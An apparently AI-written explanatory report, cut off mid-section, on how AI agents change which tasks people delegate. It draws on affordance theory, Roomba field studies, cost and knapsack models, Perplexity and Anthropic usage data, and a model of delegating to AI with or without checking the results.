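# How AI agents change which tasks people choose to delegate

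## What it means for a tool to change the task

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out many steps towards a goal with little human involvement. It can write and run a program, sort through years of records or monitor a long computation for faults from a request in ordinary language. People choose what to delegate partly based on what agents do cheaply and visibly well. Delegating often changes only who does the work, but sometimes it also changes what the person is trying to achieve, because the agent handles a similar goal better than the original one.

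Delegating a task to an agent means giving it some discretion over how to do the work. A shopkeeper who sorts a spreadsheet decides every step, but one who asks an agent to find out why sales fell lets it choose the data, the method and when to stop. The person who delegates the task is still responsible for it. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (2026), which draws on interviews with 17 scientists, gives the example of a researcher who delegates a literature review and still has to check whether the system overlooked conflicting evidence.

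Suppose the owner of a small online shop notices that regular customers have stopped ordering, and wants fewer of them to leave. It might help to phone lost customers and ask what went wrong, change the courier, or answer complaints faster. The owner also has an AI agent and has seen it turn a folder of sales records into clear charts, so the owner asks it for a self-updating dashboard that shows how many customers left each month and what they used to buy. The agent delivers the dashboard within the hour and the figures are right, but the dashboard only tracks the departures the owner wanted to reduce.

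Nobody in this story has made an obvious mistake. The dashboard might even be the best first step, if it shows the owner that most departures follow a late delivery. It might also take up the afternoon the owner would have spent making the phone calls.

### Affordances, real and perceived

The psychologist James J. Gibson coined the word "affordance" in 1966 for what an environment offers an animal, whether good or bad. An affordance depends on both the environment and the animal. A step one metre high may offer a tired adult a seat, but a crawling infant cannot climb it. Gibson's sense covers every physically possible action, so a person in a room with an armchair and a softball could throw the chair and sit on the ball. In *The Design of Everyday Things* (1988), Donald Norman narrowed the term for designers to the actions a person readily perceives as possible. What people perceive depends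 on their goals and past experience, and nearly everyone will sit on the chair and throw the ball.

Norman's sense of "affordance" fits delegation better because people can only ask for what occurs to them. In the rest of this report, an affordance is an action that a particular user perceives a tool as making possible or easy for them.

William Gaver called an affordance hidden when an action is possible but nobody notices it, and false when people see a possibility that does not exist. The shop's agent may be able to read two years of complaint emails and rank the grievances in them, but an owner who has only seen it draw charts will probably not ask it to. A text box that accepts any request gives few clues about which requests will turn out well, so users have to rely on what they have already seen work.

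### Choosing, wording and accepting

The owner's goal could have changed at any of three points, and the same dashboard could result from each.

The change could have happened during task selection, which means choosing which tasks to do and which of those to delegate. In that case, the owner compared a dashboard that takes an hour with a week of awkward phone calls, and picked the dashboard before typing anything.

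Wording a request for an agent can change the task. Suppose a business owner wants help keeping customers. The agent needs to know what counts as leaving, so the owner writes "no order in 90 days". That definition counts someone who only buys presents each December as having left, but not a furious customer who ordered last week. The owner may then work on reducing the number of customers who meet that definition.

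The task could also change when the owner accepts the result. The owner asks for ways to keep customers, the agent returns a dashboard with a few general suggestions underneath, and the owner considers the job finished. One reason people might do this is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output and overlook contrary evidence.

The three changes leave different evidence for researchers to study. When the change happens at acceptance, an observer can compare the request with the result and see how they differ. A change in the wording leaves a written request but usually no record of the intention behind it. A change in the choice of task leaves almost no evidence, because no log records the phone calls that the owner never made.

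Records of how scientists use ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, bear on all three points. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Those exploring research directions often asked the AI to propose what to investigate, so they were already using the tool when they chose the task. Those developing a specific research question typically brought their own and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. On average, the scientists followed up on the AI's output after about a third of requests. They did not necessarily accept the rest uncritically, since they could check a result without typing another message. The messages also cannot show what these scientists would have studied without the tool, so they cannot establish that it changed anyone's goals. All three authors work for or with OpenAI, and much of this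 use is conversation rather than delegation to an agent.

### Robot vacuums and the task-artifact cycle

Tools changed tasks long before AI agents existed. Researchers in human–computer interaction call this process the task-artifact cycle, which John Carroll, Wendy Kellogg and Mary Beth Rosson described in 1991. Designers look at what people do and build an artifact to meet their requirements. The artifact makes some actions possible or easy and rules others out. People adjust what they do, their adjusted task has new requirements, and the designers start again. *Integrating Development of Task and Object Models*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes the same dependence, in which tasks set the requirements for a new system and the system's characteristics then create constraints or opportunities for the tasks. On this account, designers should expect a tool to change the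 task even when it meets the task's original requirements exactly.

For *My Roomba Is Rambo* (2007), Sung, Guo and colleagues interviewed 30 owners of the Roomba, a small robot vacuum cleaner. Twenty-seven of the households had altered their homes to suit it. They lifted cables off the floor, moved furniture and raised chairs so that the robot could pass underneath. One owner threw away a rug whose long pile kept catching in the brushes, and another replaced a refrigerator with one the robot could fit under. The chores changed as well. Cleaning took longer than with an ordinary vacuum cleaner, though in smaller pieces. Owners also had to rescue the robot when it got stuck and clear fine dust from its brushes and motors. Clearing the dust took about 15 minutes, and most owners did it nearly every time.

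This looks like a failure by the usual measure of a labour-saving device, yet the owners were delighted. They reported cleaner floors, and some families had become tidier because they knew the robot would run in the morning. But Sung and colleagues recruited from an online forum for Roomba enthusiasts and looked for people strongly attached to the machine, so the figure of 27 in 30 can't be generalised to all owners.

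A later study avoided that problem by giving the robots away. In *Domestic Robot Ecology*, Sung, Grinter and Christensen (2010) placed Roombas in 30 households around Atlanta that had never owned a robotic appliance. They followed each household for about six months, making 149 visits in total. Before the robot arrived, each household drew a plan of its home and marked where it expected to run the machine. All of them marked the entire indoor area. The Roomba could not map a house, however, and one notable habit was to run it in a single room at a time and rotate the rooms. One household that had marked all three floors ended up running it only in busy areas such as the living room and kitchen.

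Some people did not want a robot if they had to clear the floor for it. One man said so in advance, and he stopped after a few trials for that reason. Households also disagreed in an earlier Roomba study by Jodi Forlizzi, according to the NSF, the US government's science funding agency. Some decided that a machine that cleaned under the furniture was worth the effort of keeping clutter off the floor, while a family with many fringed rugs concluded that the robot was not meant for a house like theirs.

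These studies are good evidence that a tool can change a task and its surroundings, but weaker evidence of goal substitution, which means replacing one's goal with a nearby one that the tool handles better. Roomba owners wanted clean floors both before and after they got the robot, and many wanted them cleaner afterwards. The retreat from whole house to single room comes closest to a reduced goal, but Sung and colleagues compared where people planned to run the robot with where they ran it. A family that ran it only in the kitchen may still have cleaned the bedrooms with the old vacuum cleaner.

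The shop owner does the equivalent of moving the furniture by recasting a problem about customers as one about sales records, which the agent can read. This change is harder to notice than a missing rug. It also happens faster, because the user can act as the designer too, asking the agent for a new artifact in a sentence and repeating the whole cycle several times in a day.

### How uneven agents' abilities are

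AI agents do some tasks better than others, which gives people a reason to be selective about what they delegate. OpenAI's November report *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents perform for the company's own researchers, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without human intervention in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems. The estimate was only 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers.

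Agents' estimated success rate without intervention rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents over those months. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) concludes that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rise.

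A team's overall success rate can rise because it delegates different tasks, even if the agents don't improve. The overall rate is the average of the rates for each kind of task, weighted by how often people delegate that kind. Imagine a team that delegates only monitoring and serving code, in equal numbers, at the two rates above. Its overall rate is 0.5 × 79% + 0.5 × 25% = 52%. If the team learns from experience and shifts to three monitoring tasks for every coding task, the rate becomes 0.75 × 79% + 0.25 × 25% = 65.5%. Someone who saw only the overall rate could not tell this shift from an improvement in the agents.

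The mix of tasks delegated at OpenAI appears to have shifted. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), an earlier report in the series published in September, sorted the agents' output by type of work. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs, while high-level planning remained a very small share. Agents do monitoring well and researchers increasingly delegate it, as one would expect if people delegate what works. But the researchers were also running more experiments, which leaves more to monitor regardless of what agents are good at. The small share for planning is ambiguous too, because output was measured by volume of text and a decision can be short. OpenAI maintains that people still set its research priorities. The figures are relevant to the mix of delegated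 tasks, but they contain no evidence that any researcher gave up one goal for another.

### Two questions

The shop owner's case raises the questions of whether the goal changes and whether the user is worse off. It is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to the other.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It arranges goals in a hierarchy in which lower-level goals serve higher-level ones. For the owner with the dashboard, seeing which customers leave is a lower-level goal that serves the higher-level goal of keeping them. As long as the owner uses the dashboard to decide what to do next, the hierarchy is intact and only the task has changed. If the owner starts to treat an accurate, well-designed dashboard as the achievement and stops asking whether customers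 stay, the lower goal has replaced the higher one. Chin and colleagues count replacing productive goals with unproductive ones among the ways people lose control, and they argue that AI far short of superintelligence can contribute to such losses. Their argument is conceptual and does not establish how often this happens.

Whether the user is worse off depends on outcome drift, the gap between what delegation produces and what the user wanted and would still want on reflection. The definition includes reflection because people sometimes drop a goal for good reasons. Suppose the owner learns from the dashboard that most of the departing customers returned half of what they bought and cost the shop money. If the owner decides to let them go and look after the others, the goal has changed, but the owner is better off. If the owner instead still wants to keep those customers but spends a month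 refining charts while a courier keeps losing parcels, the shop loses a month's worth of customers even though the goal hasn't changed.

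## How cheaper execution changes which tasks get done

A shop owner who asks for a dashboard instead of phoning lost customers does so partly because the dashboard takes an hour and the calls take a week. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (2026) presents a simple economic model of such choices and data on users of two products from the AI company Perplexity. Its corresponding authors are Jeremy Yang of Harvard Business School and Jerry Ma of Perplexity. The model covers how people do a given task and, when their time is limited, which tasks they do at all.

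### A fixed cost and a cost per step

The researchers treat a task as a number of steps, such as looking up a fact, doing a calculation or running some code. The cost to the user is

cost = fixed cost + cost per step × number of steps.

A person using a chat assistant asks a question, reads the answer, decides what to do next and does it. Starting takes little effort, since the opening question is often a single sentence, but every step takes up the person's time. A person using an agent has to describe the objective properly at the start and review the result at the end, so the fixed effort is greater. The steps in between take little of the person's time because the agent plans and carries them out.

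Short tasks are therefore cheaper with the chat assistant and long ones with the agent. The two cost the same when the number of steps equals

threshold = (agent's fixed cost − chat's fixed cost) ÷ (chat's cost per step − agent's cost per step).

Suppose a shop owner spends 1 minute starting a chat and 6 minutes on each step, or 16 minutes briefing and reviewing an agent and 1 minute on each step. The agent saves time on tasks above a threshold of (16 − 1) ÷ (6 − 1) = 3 steps. A two-step task takes 13 minutes by chat and 18 with the agent, while a 20-step task takes 121 minutes by chat and 36 with the agent. The threshold could be higher or lower for someone choosing between the agent and doing the work by hand, because manual work takes a different amount of time than chat.

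Most people have more possible tasks than time, so in the model the user has a fixed budget and a list of tasks, each with a value. The user picks the set of tasks with the highest total value that fits the budget, and each chosen task goes to whichever kind of AI uses less of the budget. This is a 0–1 knapsack problem, in which each item is either packed whole or left out.

In this model, gaining access to an agent never lowers the total value of what the user gets done. The user can still do every task the old way with the same resources, so every set of tasks that fitted the budget before still fits, and the agent adds new sets to choose from. The researchers also predict that net value, meaning the value of the tasks minus the resources spent on them, will not fall if the user was already spending the whole budget. Otherwise it could fall, because the user in the model keeps adding any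 task that fits the budget and has some value. For example, a person with a free afternoon might fill it with tasks the agent has made feasible, even though the free time was worth more to them.

One assumption in the model is that a task with more steps is worth at least as much as a task with fewer. Agents make longer tasks practical to delegate, so under this assumption the newly practical tasks are at least as valuable as the old ones. Real tasks often break this rule. For example, a five-minute call to a courier could keep more customers than a 40-step sales analysis. The prediction about total value still holds in such cases because it doesn't depend on the length of tasks. But it does depend on the user knowing what each task is worth, which is another assumption in the model.

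### Ten hours in the shop

An invented example shows how much depends on that knowledge. The shop owner has 10 hours this month to spend on keeping customers. Interviewing people who left takes 8 hours and is worth 10, in whatever unit the owner uses to compare tasks. Five other tasks would suit an agent, and each takes 5 hours by hand. Their apparent values are 4 for the dashboard, 4 for a series of emails to lapsed customers, 3 for a report on rivals' prices, 3 for a clearer returns page and 2 for better product labels.

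Without an agent, the owner does the interviews. The two best alternatives would use up all 10 hours and seem worth only 8 together.

With an agent, each of the five tasks takes 2 hours, including the time to brief the agent and review the result. All five now fit into the month and together seem worth 16. The interviews plus the best agent task would also take 10 hours but seem worth only 14, so the owner drops the interviews. The interviews take no longer than before and are still the most valuable single task on the list, but the same 8 hours are now enough for four agent tasks that together seem worth 12.

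If those values are right, the owner has made a good decision and gets 16 instead of 10. But the agent tasks may be worth only half what they seem, for example, if the dashboard repeats what the owner already knew and few lapsed customers open the emails. The owner then gets 8, less than the 10 available before the agent. Spending the same 10 hours on the interviews and one agent task would have brought in 12.

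| Real value of the agent tasks, as a share of what they seem worth | All five agent tasks | Interviews and the best agent task | Interviews alone, before the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16 | 14 | 10 |
| 75% | 12 | 13 | 10 |
| 50% | 8 | 12 | 10 |

The owner chooses the five agent tasks in every row because the owner can see only the values in the top row. This choice is no longer the best one when the real share falls below about 83%, and below 62.5% it leaves the owner worse off than before the agent. Between those figures, the mistake is hard to notice because an owner who compares this month with an ordinary month last year will see an improvement, even though a better month was possible.

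Overrating does harm when the owner overrates the agent's tasks by a larger proportion than the interviews, because this can change the ranking. Overrating every task by the same proportion would leave the ranking unchanged. One reason to expect uneven overrating is that an agent lengthens the list of tasks the owner could get done. If the owner's estimates are rough, the tasks at the top of a long list will tend to be ones the owner has overrated.

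The result is harsher because each task must be done whole or not at all. Suppose the owner could interview customers one hour at a time, with each hour worth 1.25. The best-looking plan would then keep 2 hours of interviews alongside the four best agent tasks, for an apparent total of 16.5, instead of dropping the interviews entirely. Even in two hours of talking to former customers, the owner might learn that nobody left because of the product labels.

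Throughout this example the owner still wants to keep customers, so none of it is goal substitution.

### What Perplexity's users asked an agent to do

Perplexity Search, the chat assistant in the study, answers a question with text and cited sources. Perplexity Computer is an agent. The user describes an outcome, and the agent searches, writes code, produces documents and passes parts of the work to subagents until it has something to deliver. The data cover 27 February to 27 May 2026.

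To compare how long tasks take with Computer and with Search, the researchers found 10,000 pairs of sessions in which the opening requests to the two products were almost identical. Computer worked on its own for an average of 26 minutes per session, and Search for 33 seconds. The researchers estimated that a person with only Search would take 269 minutes to finish the task, while a person with Computer would take 36. Because both sessions in a pair concern the same task, this comparison doesn't show which tasks people choose.

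The researchers compared all kinds of requests that the same people sent to Computer and Search. Using the same people matters because adventurous users might be keener on agents and also bring unusual tasks to any tool. Among 8,000 users in eight occupational groups, requests to Computer fell outside the user's main occupation more often than requests to Search, by an average of 9 percentage points. The researchers also classified 10,000 requests from 5,000 people who used both products. Half of the requests to Computer called for creating something new, compared with 26% of those to Search. Requests to Computer also drew on more fields of knowledge, an average of 2.40 compared with 1.74.

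The result that comes closest to showing people choosing new tasks is a comparison of their requests to Computer with their searches. The researchers matched requests to O*NET, a US government database that describes occupations at several levels of detail. They found that 23% of requests to Computer involved at least one specific task that never appeared in the same users' searches. The share was 5% at the next broader level and under 1% for broad kinds of activity. The new tasks were therefore mostly within kinds of work that these users had also searched about.

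This is weaker evidence of new work than it may look. An accountant who has built spreadsheets by hand for years may never have asked Search about them, so their first spreadsheet request to Computer would count as a task absent from Search. Requests to Computer also contained more tasks on average (3.81, against 2.38 for Search), which gave each request more chances to include one that Search had never received. The researchers' cost model also predicts that people with both products will send long tasks to the agent and short ones to the assistant, which would produce a difference between the products even if nobody took on anything new. Perplexity, which supplied the data and employs one of the corresponding authors, also had a commercial interest in the results because it sells both products.

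### Work that would otherwise have gone undone

For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them and analysed records from Claude Code, its coding agent. Respondents estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would otherwise not have been done. The report's examples of this work include larger versions of existing projects, tedious but useful jobs such as documentation and testing, experiments that would not have been worth doing by hand, and nice-to-have tools such as an interactive data dashboard.

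Some of this extra work appears in the Claude Code records, where 8.6% of tasks were fixes for what the staff called "papercuts", small irritations such as badly structured code that people usually put off repairing. That figure can't confirm or refute the 27%, which is the respondents' estimate, covers all their work with Claude and includes much more than small repairs. To make that estimate, they had to imagine a year without a tool they use every day.

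In the interviews, engineers and researchers explained when they delegate work to Claude, and several of their reasons fit the cost model closely. One person probably wouldn't use Claude for a task that takes less than ten minutes, as one would expect if delegating even a small task takes a lot of setup. Another described a "cold start problem", in which Claude lacks the background knowledge that a team member has about the team's code, and writing it down can take longer than doing the job. People preferred to delegate self-contained tasks, which need less explaining, and tasks whose results they could check easily.

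Other reasons had less to do with time. Staff delegated code whose quality was not critical (such as throwaway scripts), simple work in areas they did not know well, and tasks that bored them. On average, respondents said they would not have enjoyed doing 44% of their Claude-assisted work themselves. For these people, tedium is part of the burden of a task, so an agent can make a dull task much less burdensome even when it saves only a few minutes.

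None of these reasons concerns how much a task matters to the company, because the staff were explaining why Claude should do a task, not why it should be done at all. They generally kept strategy, design and decisions that needed knowledge of the organisation for themselves. More than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. They were keeping the kind of work that the shop owner gave up, although delegated tasks still compete with it for time in the working day.

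Whether the new work displaced old work depends on how much more productive the staff became. Respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work, and about 27% of that was new, so new work made up about 16% of everything they did. They also reported a 50% productivity gain. With that gain, a person who used to produce 100 units of work now produces 150, of which 24 are new and 126 are the old kind, so the amount of old work has not fallen. With a gain of only 10%, the person would produce 110 units, of which about 18 would be new, and old work would fall to about 92. Old work shrinks if the gain is below roughly 19%. This rough calculation treats shares of work as shares of output. People can also misjudge their productivity gains. The research nonprofit METR found that experienced developers overestimated how much AI had sped them up.

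Respondents reported spending slightly less time on most categories of task and producing considerably more. Anthropic could not tell whether the saved time went into more engineering, reviewing Claude's output or life outside work. Some people spent more time, either because they had to clean up Claude's code or because they persisted with problems they would once have abandoned. These findings come from Anthropic's survey of its own employees about its own product, and the models they used in August 2025 were much weaker than those of late 2026.

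### When attention becomes the budget

A year later, agents were doing far more of the company's work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. The company was also producing more code per employee, closing more sales per representative and processing more contracts, and individual employees produced more as they took up new tools. The rise in sales is some evidence that the extra activity was useful, because closed sales are closer than lines of code to what a business wants. These figures do not show how much of the rise in output the agents caused, since employees may have adopted the tools just when they had more to do.

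Human attention is now the bottleneck at Anthropic. The cost model can explain this, because a person still has to brief the agent and review its work, however cheap the steps become. At 16 minutes for each delegated task, as in the shop owner's case, a person can delegate at most 30 tasks in an eight-hour day. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that non-technical employees would need half their working week just to read everything their agents write. Employees have responded with what the researchers call "meta-work", which includes building tools to see what the agents are doing and monitoring chains of agents.

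*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026), a commentary by an engineer who writes about software and complex systems, reports that the infrastructure group has the highest estimated share of new work that exists only because of the agents, at 29%. Hochstein also points out that the agents spend more time waiting for people than working, and that the Anthropic researchers do not discuss whether keeping them busy matters to the business. An employee who treated idle agents as the problem to solve would be working to keep agents busy rather than to serve the business. The Anthropic study contains no evidence that anyone has done this, but it could happen because idle agents may be easier to notice than neglected customers.

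More activity also may not increase finished products by the same amount. The Perplexity researchers cite a study by Demirer and colleagues of more than 100,000 software developers, in which autonomous coding agents raised coding activity by 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and the number of releases by 30%.

### Borrowing from other people's jobs

When tasks become easier to carry out, people can also take on work that used to belong to someone else. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026), published in September, examines how people use ChatGPT for tasks outside their typical occupation. According to *OpenAI最新研究* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news service 财联社, OpenAI's researchers analysed more than 1.5 million work-related messages that US users sent between April and July. They identified each person's occupation from the role given when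 signing up for a business account. Much of this use is conversation rather than delegation to an agent, but it is relevant to which tasks people attempt when help is easy to get.

The researchers followed about 6,200 workers over the four months. Tasks from other occupations that a worker had already tried made up 13.1% of that worker's AI activity in April and 25.9% in July. Part of the rise is built into the measure, because the longer researchers follow people, the more tasks they will have already tried. A comparison between workers is more informative. Workers who used ChatGPT for a particular outside task one month had a 23.6% chance of using it for the same task the next month, compared with 8.4% for similar workers who hadn't. The difference may reflect a new habit, or some people's jobs may require the task every month.

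Workers who tried ChatGPT for tasks outside their own occupation returned to some tasks more than others. Of those who first used it for customer communication, 54.1% did so again the following month, compared with 44.2% for advertising copy and 9.9% for legal research. 财联社 suggests that people return to tasks where mistakes are less dangerous. That is plausible, but the difference may also reflect how often each task comes up, since a designer, for example, has to write to customers far more often than research a point of law.

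These figures don't show whether people are taking on new work or getting new help with old duties. OpenAI's earlier report from July, *How AI is expanding what people do at work*, sorted messages into generic work, work within the sender's occupation and work from another occupation. About 35.2% of designers' messages involved another occupation's work, compared with 18.5% of engineers'. But according to Axios' *Workers are crossing job boundaries with AI, OpenAI research shows* (2026), the researchers cautioned that they, too, could not tell whether AI was creating this work or helping people with responsibilities they already had. Nearly 19% of work requests at the smallest businesses crossed occupational boundaries, against about 16% at larger firms, but people who run small shops were already doing their own marketing before ChatGPT existed.

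For *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026), Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye spent eight months studying a US technology company of about 200 people, observing the office and conducting more than 40 interviews. The company paid for AI tools but did not require anyone to use them. Employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and let work spread into more of the day. Product managers and designers began to write code, and researchers took on engineering tasks. People attempted work that they would previously have outsourced, postponed or avoided.

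Engineers at the company also spent more time correcting and guiding code that colleagues had produced with AI. The Perplexity model leaves this out, because it includes only the gains and losses of the person who chooses the task. By that standard, a designer who spends 20 minutes producing a half-working feature may have made a sensible decision, even if an engineer then spends the afternoon repairing it. Ranganathan and Ye studied a single company with no comparison group, so their work is better evidence of how tasks expand than of how often they do.

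### Reorganising work around AI

A changed mix of tasks can also be the main benefit of using AI. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. If that is right, a company that kept everyone's tasks the same would miss much of the gain. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) notes that all the companies were Anthropic's customers and that the researchers chose them for variety, not as a representative sample.

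*A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, gives several examples from the interviews. A former airport operations manager built software to track vehicles. A quality inspector at a chemical plant, who had no programming experience, made a program to monitor filtration rates. Both knew the problem well and had lacked only the means to build a solution, so AI seems to have let them pursue a goal they already had.

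The operations director of a large law firm also considered using AI to build a recruitment dashboard, but decided against it after working out the cost. The story appears in the article's discussion of who will maintain all the software that people outside technical teams are now building. A dashboard that takes an hour to make can need attention for years, and a buyer who counts only the first hour will underestimate its fixed cost, as the shop owner may have done.

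In some interviews, AI also saved one person time but made more work for others. Some heavy users passed seven-page AI-written instructions to the IT team or sent AI-written emails to the whole company, until a colleague said they would not read them. Other employees kept the saved time for themselves. One executive found staff reluctant to reveal how much time AI saved them, because they wanted to spend the ten hours a week walking their dogs. According to 虎嗅网, only 7% of the uses with a clear benefit directly helped employees, while 55% increased the company's output.

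### Where the saved effort goes

The field studies count tasks that people did with AI, and they give good reason to think that people add tasks when execution takes less effort. But the researchers did not record what the same people had meant to do and then dropped. In the shop, researchers using this method would count five finished tasks and might report that the owner had become more productive. To find a displaced goal, they would have to ask the owner at the start of the month what mattered most, then check at the end what had happened to it and ask whether the owner still cared about it.

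Frontier's *The Future of Work in the AI Era* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 7,137 knowledge workers at 66 organisations, some of whom received an AI assistant built into their usual software. Active users spent about two fewer hours a week on email, but the experimenters did not detect a broader shift in how people divided their time between tasks. The tool was an assistant, not an agent, so each step still needed a person. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that saving time changes what people work on.

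People could also use the time an agent saves to choose better, which in the shop would mean finding out which of the tasks is worth doing. Peter Todd and Izak Benbasat tested a similar hope when many researchers expected computers to improve decisions by making information easier to analyse. *The Use of Information in Decision Making* (1992) reports two experiments in which participants chose between options with several attributes, much as someone might compare flats by rent, size and distance from work. Some participants had a computer program to help them compare the options. The experimenters asked participants to think aloud and recorded how much information they used.

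Participants with the program used no more information than those without it. They behaved as though saving effort was an important goal in itself, and used much of the program's help to make the decision easier rather than more thorough. If the shop owner behaves the same way, they will not use the hours the agent saves to work out what the interviews are worth.

A person comparing flats can weigh every attribute of every flat, which is thorough but laborious. A common shortcut is to reject any flat above a certain rent, then any below a certain size, and so on until one remains. The shortcut can throw out an excellent flat that costs slightly too much. In later experiments, including those in *Inducing Compensatory Information Processing through Decision Aids that Facilitate Effort Reduction* (2000), Todd and Benbasat found that people would weigh the attributes against each other if a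 program made this easy enough compared with the shortcut.

The effect on what gets done therefore depends heavily on which part of the work the agent makes easier. If it only makes dashboards easier to build, the owner gets more dashboards. If it reads two years of complaint emails and summarises why people left, the owner can more easily work out what the shop should do, and may then find that the interviews are worth the time. Evidence from Perplexity's users is somewhat encouraging. In matched sessions, their follow-up requests to Computer less often directed the next step and more often checked or extended the work, so they put some of the effort they saved on execution back into the same task.

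In Todd and Benbasat's laboratory experiments, participants made choices in pursuit of a goal set by the experimenters. The experiments are good evidence that making analysis easier can change how carefully people pursue a goal, but participants could not replace the goal with another one.

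## Why work that is easy to check gets chosen

The cost model in the previous section treated reviewing an agent's work as part of a fixed cost that was the same for every task, but some results are much easier to review than others. The shop owner can test a new checkout page by placing an order. If the agent instead reports that customers left because deliveries were slow, the owner may have to repeat much of the analysis to check this. Anthropic's engineers took this difference into account by preferring to delegate work they could check easily.

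### An employee who delegates without checking

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models an employee with one task, which either succeeds or fails. The employee can do it by hand, delegate it to an AI and use the result unchecked, or delegate it and check the result. If the employee finds an error, they redo the task by hand. More checking finds more errors, but with diminishing returns.

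The employee picks the option with the highest return:

return = benefit × chance of success − loss × chance of failure − cost of effort.

The employer's return has the same form, but the employer has more at stake and bears only part of the burden of the employee's effort. In the default example, the task succeeds 75% of the time by hand and 65% of the time if the AI does it alone. The employee gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure, while the employer gains 14 or loses 12. The employer bears 30% of the burden of effort, and the AI's own work adds none.

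Suppose doing the task by hand costs this employee 2. The returns from manual work are then

employee: 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 2 = 2.5

employer: 0.75 × 14 − 0.25 × 12 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.9.

If the employee delegates the task and does not check it, they are

employee: 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1

employer: 0.65 × 14 − 0.35 × 12 = 4.9.

The employee gains 0.6 and the employer loses 2. The chance of success has fallen by 10 percentage points. Success is worth 14 more than failure to the employee, who therefore loses 1.4 from the fall but saves 2 by not doing the work. Success is worth 26 more than failure to the employer, who therefore loses 2.6 and whose share of the saved effort is only 0.6.

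Checking would help the employer, but it may not be worth the employee's trouble. In one example, checking at full effort costs the employee 1 and catches only one in six of the AI's errors. The AI fails 35% of the time, and catching a failure is worth 8.5 to the employee after the cost of redoing the task. Even the first and most productive bit of checking returns only about 0.6 for every 1 it costs, so the employee delegates without checking.

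The employee knows exactly how often the AI fails and how many failures they would catch, and chooses correctly given their own stakes, so this is not automation bias. Overestimating the AI would make the problem worse, but it occurs even when the employee judges the AI accurately.

| How the employee does the task | Chance of success | Employee's return | Employer's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 75% | 2.5 | 6.9 |
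| Delegates without checking | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegates and checks, able to catch a third of errors at full effort | 70% | 3.2 | 6.0 |
| Delegates and checks, able to catch half | 76% | 3.6 | 7.5 |
| Delegates and checks, able to catch two thirds | 80% | 4.1 | 8.6 |

In the last three rows, the employee checks only as much as suits them, which is less than full effort. Employees who could catch less than about a quarter of the errors at full effort do not check at all. The employer gains from the AI only if the employee could catch at least about 43% of the errors, but every employee in the table prefers delegating to working by hand.

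### Small differences and sudden changes

At a manual cost of 2, all employees delegate, and the amount of checking they do rises smoothly from zero as their checking ability improves. Below a manual cost of 1.4, poor checkers prefer to work by hand, and the preference switches abruptly to delegating once checking ability passes a threshold.

For example, at a manual cost of 1, an employee who could catch 41% of errors at full effort does the task by hand, while one who could catch 42% delegates it and checks at about three quarters of full effort. The employer's return drops from 7.2 with the first employee to about 7.1 with the second, because the second checks well enough to make delegation worthwhile for themselves but not for the employer.

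The drop is much larger for employees who are poor at checking. If their manual cost rises from just under 1.4 to just over it, they switch from doing everything by hand to delegating without checking. Their chance of success falls from 75% to 65%, and the employer's return falls from about 7.1 to 4.9.

A better AI can also trigger this switch. Suppose the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%. A poor checker with a manual cost of 1 now starts to delegate, because unchecked delegation returns 3.8 and working by hand returns 3.5. The employer's return falls from 7.2 to 6.2. In this example, the employer loses when the AI is good enough for the employee to delegate without checking but still clearly less reliable than the employee working by hand. The loss would disappear if the AI's success rate reached about 74%. Agents are already more reliable than people at some tasks, and for those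 tasks unchecked delegation can be the right choice for everyone.

The changes are sudden because the employee in the basic model gains or loses the same amount from each additional bit of delegation, so they delegate everything or nothing. When Huang and colleagues change the model so that each additional bit is worth less to the employee than the last, some employees delegate only part of the work and the transition becomes smoother. Some employees still delegate more than is good for the employer.

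The researchers also show how to fit the model to real records, using one clinician's diagnoses of 38 cases. With access to an AI's output, the clinician took about a third less time and matched the experts on 15 cases (39.5%), down from 17 (44.7%). A difference of two cases is far too small to test the theory, and the researchers offer the exercise only as an illustration.

An employer who can observe checking could pay for it directly. For employees with a manual cost of 2, a reward of 0.2 per unit of effort would lower the share of errors they must be able to catch before they start checking from a quarter to about a fifth. Huang and colleagues also find that training people to check is usually a cheaper way to bring them up to the employer's standard than training them to do the task faster.

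### From checking a task to choosing one

The model assumes a fixed task, but a person's ability to catch errors depends on the task as well as the person. The same numbers can therefore be used to compare two tasks.

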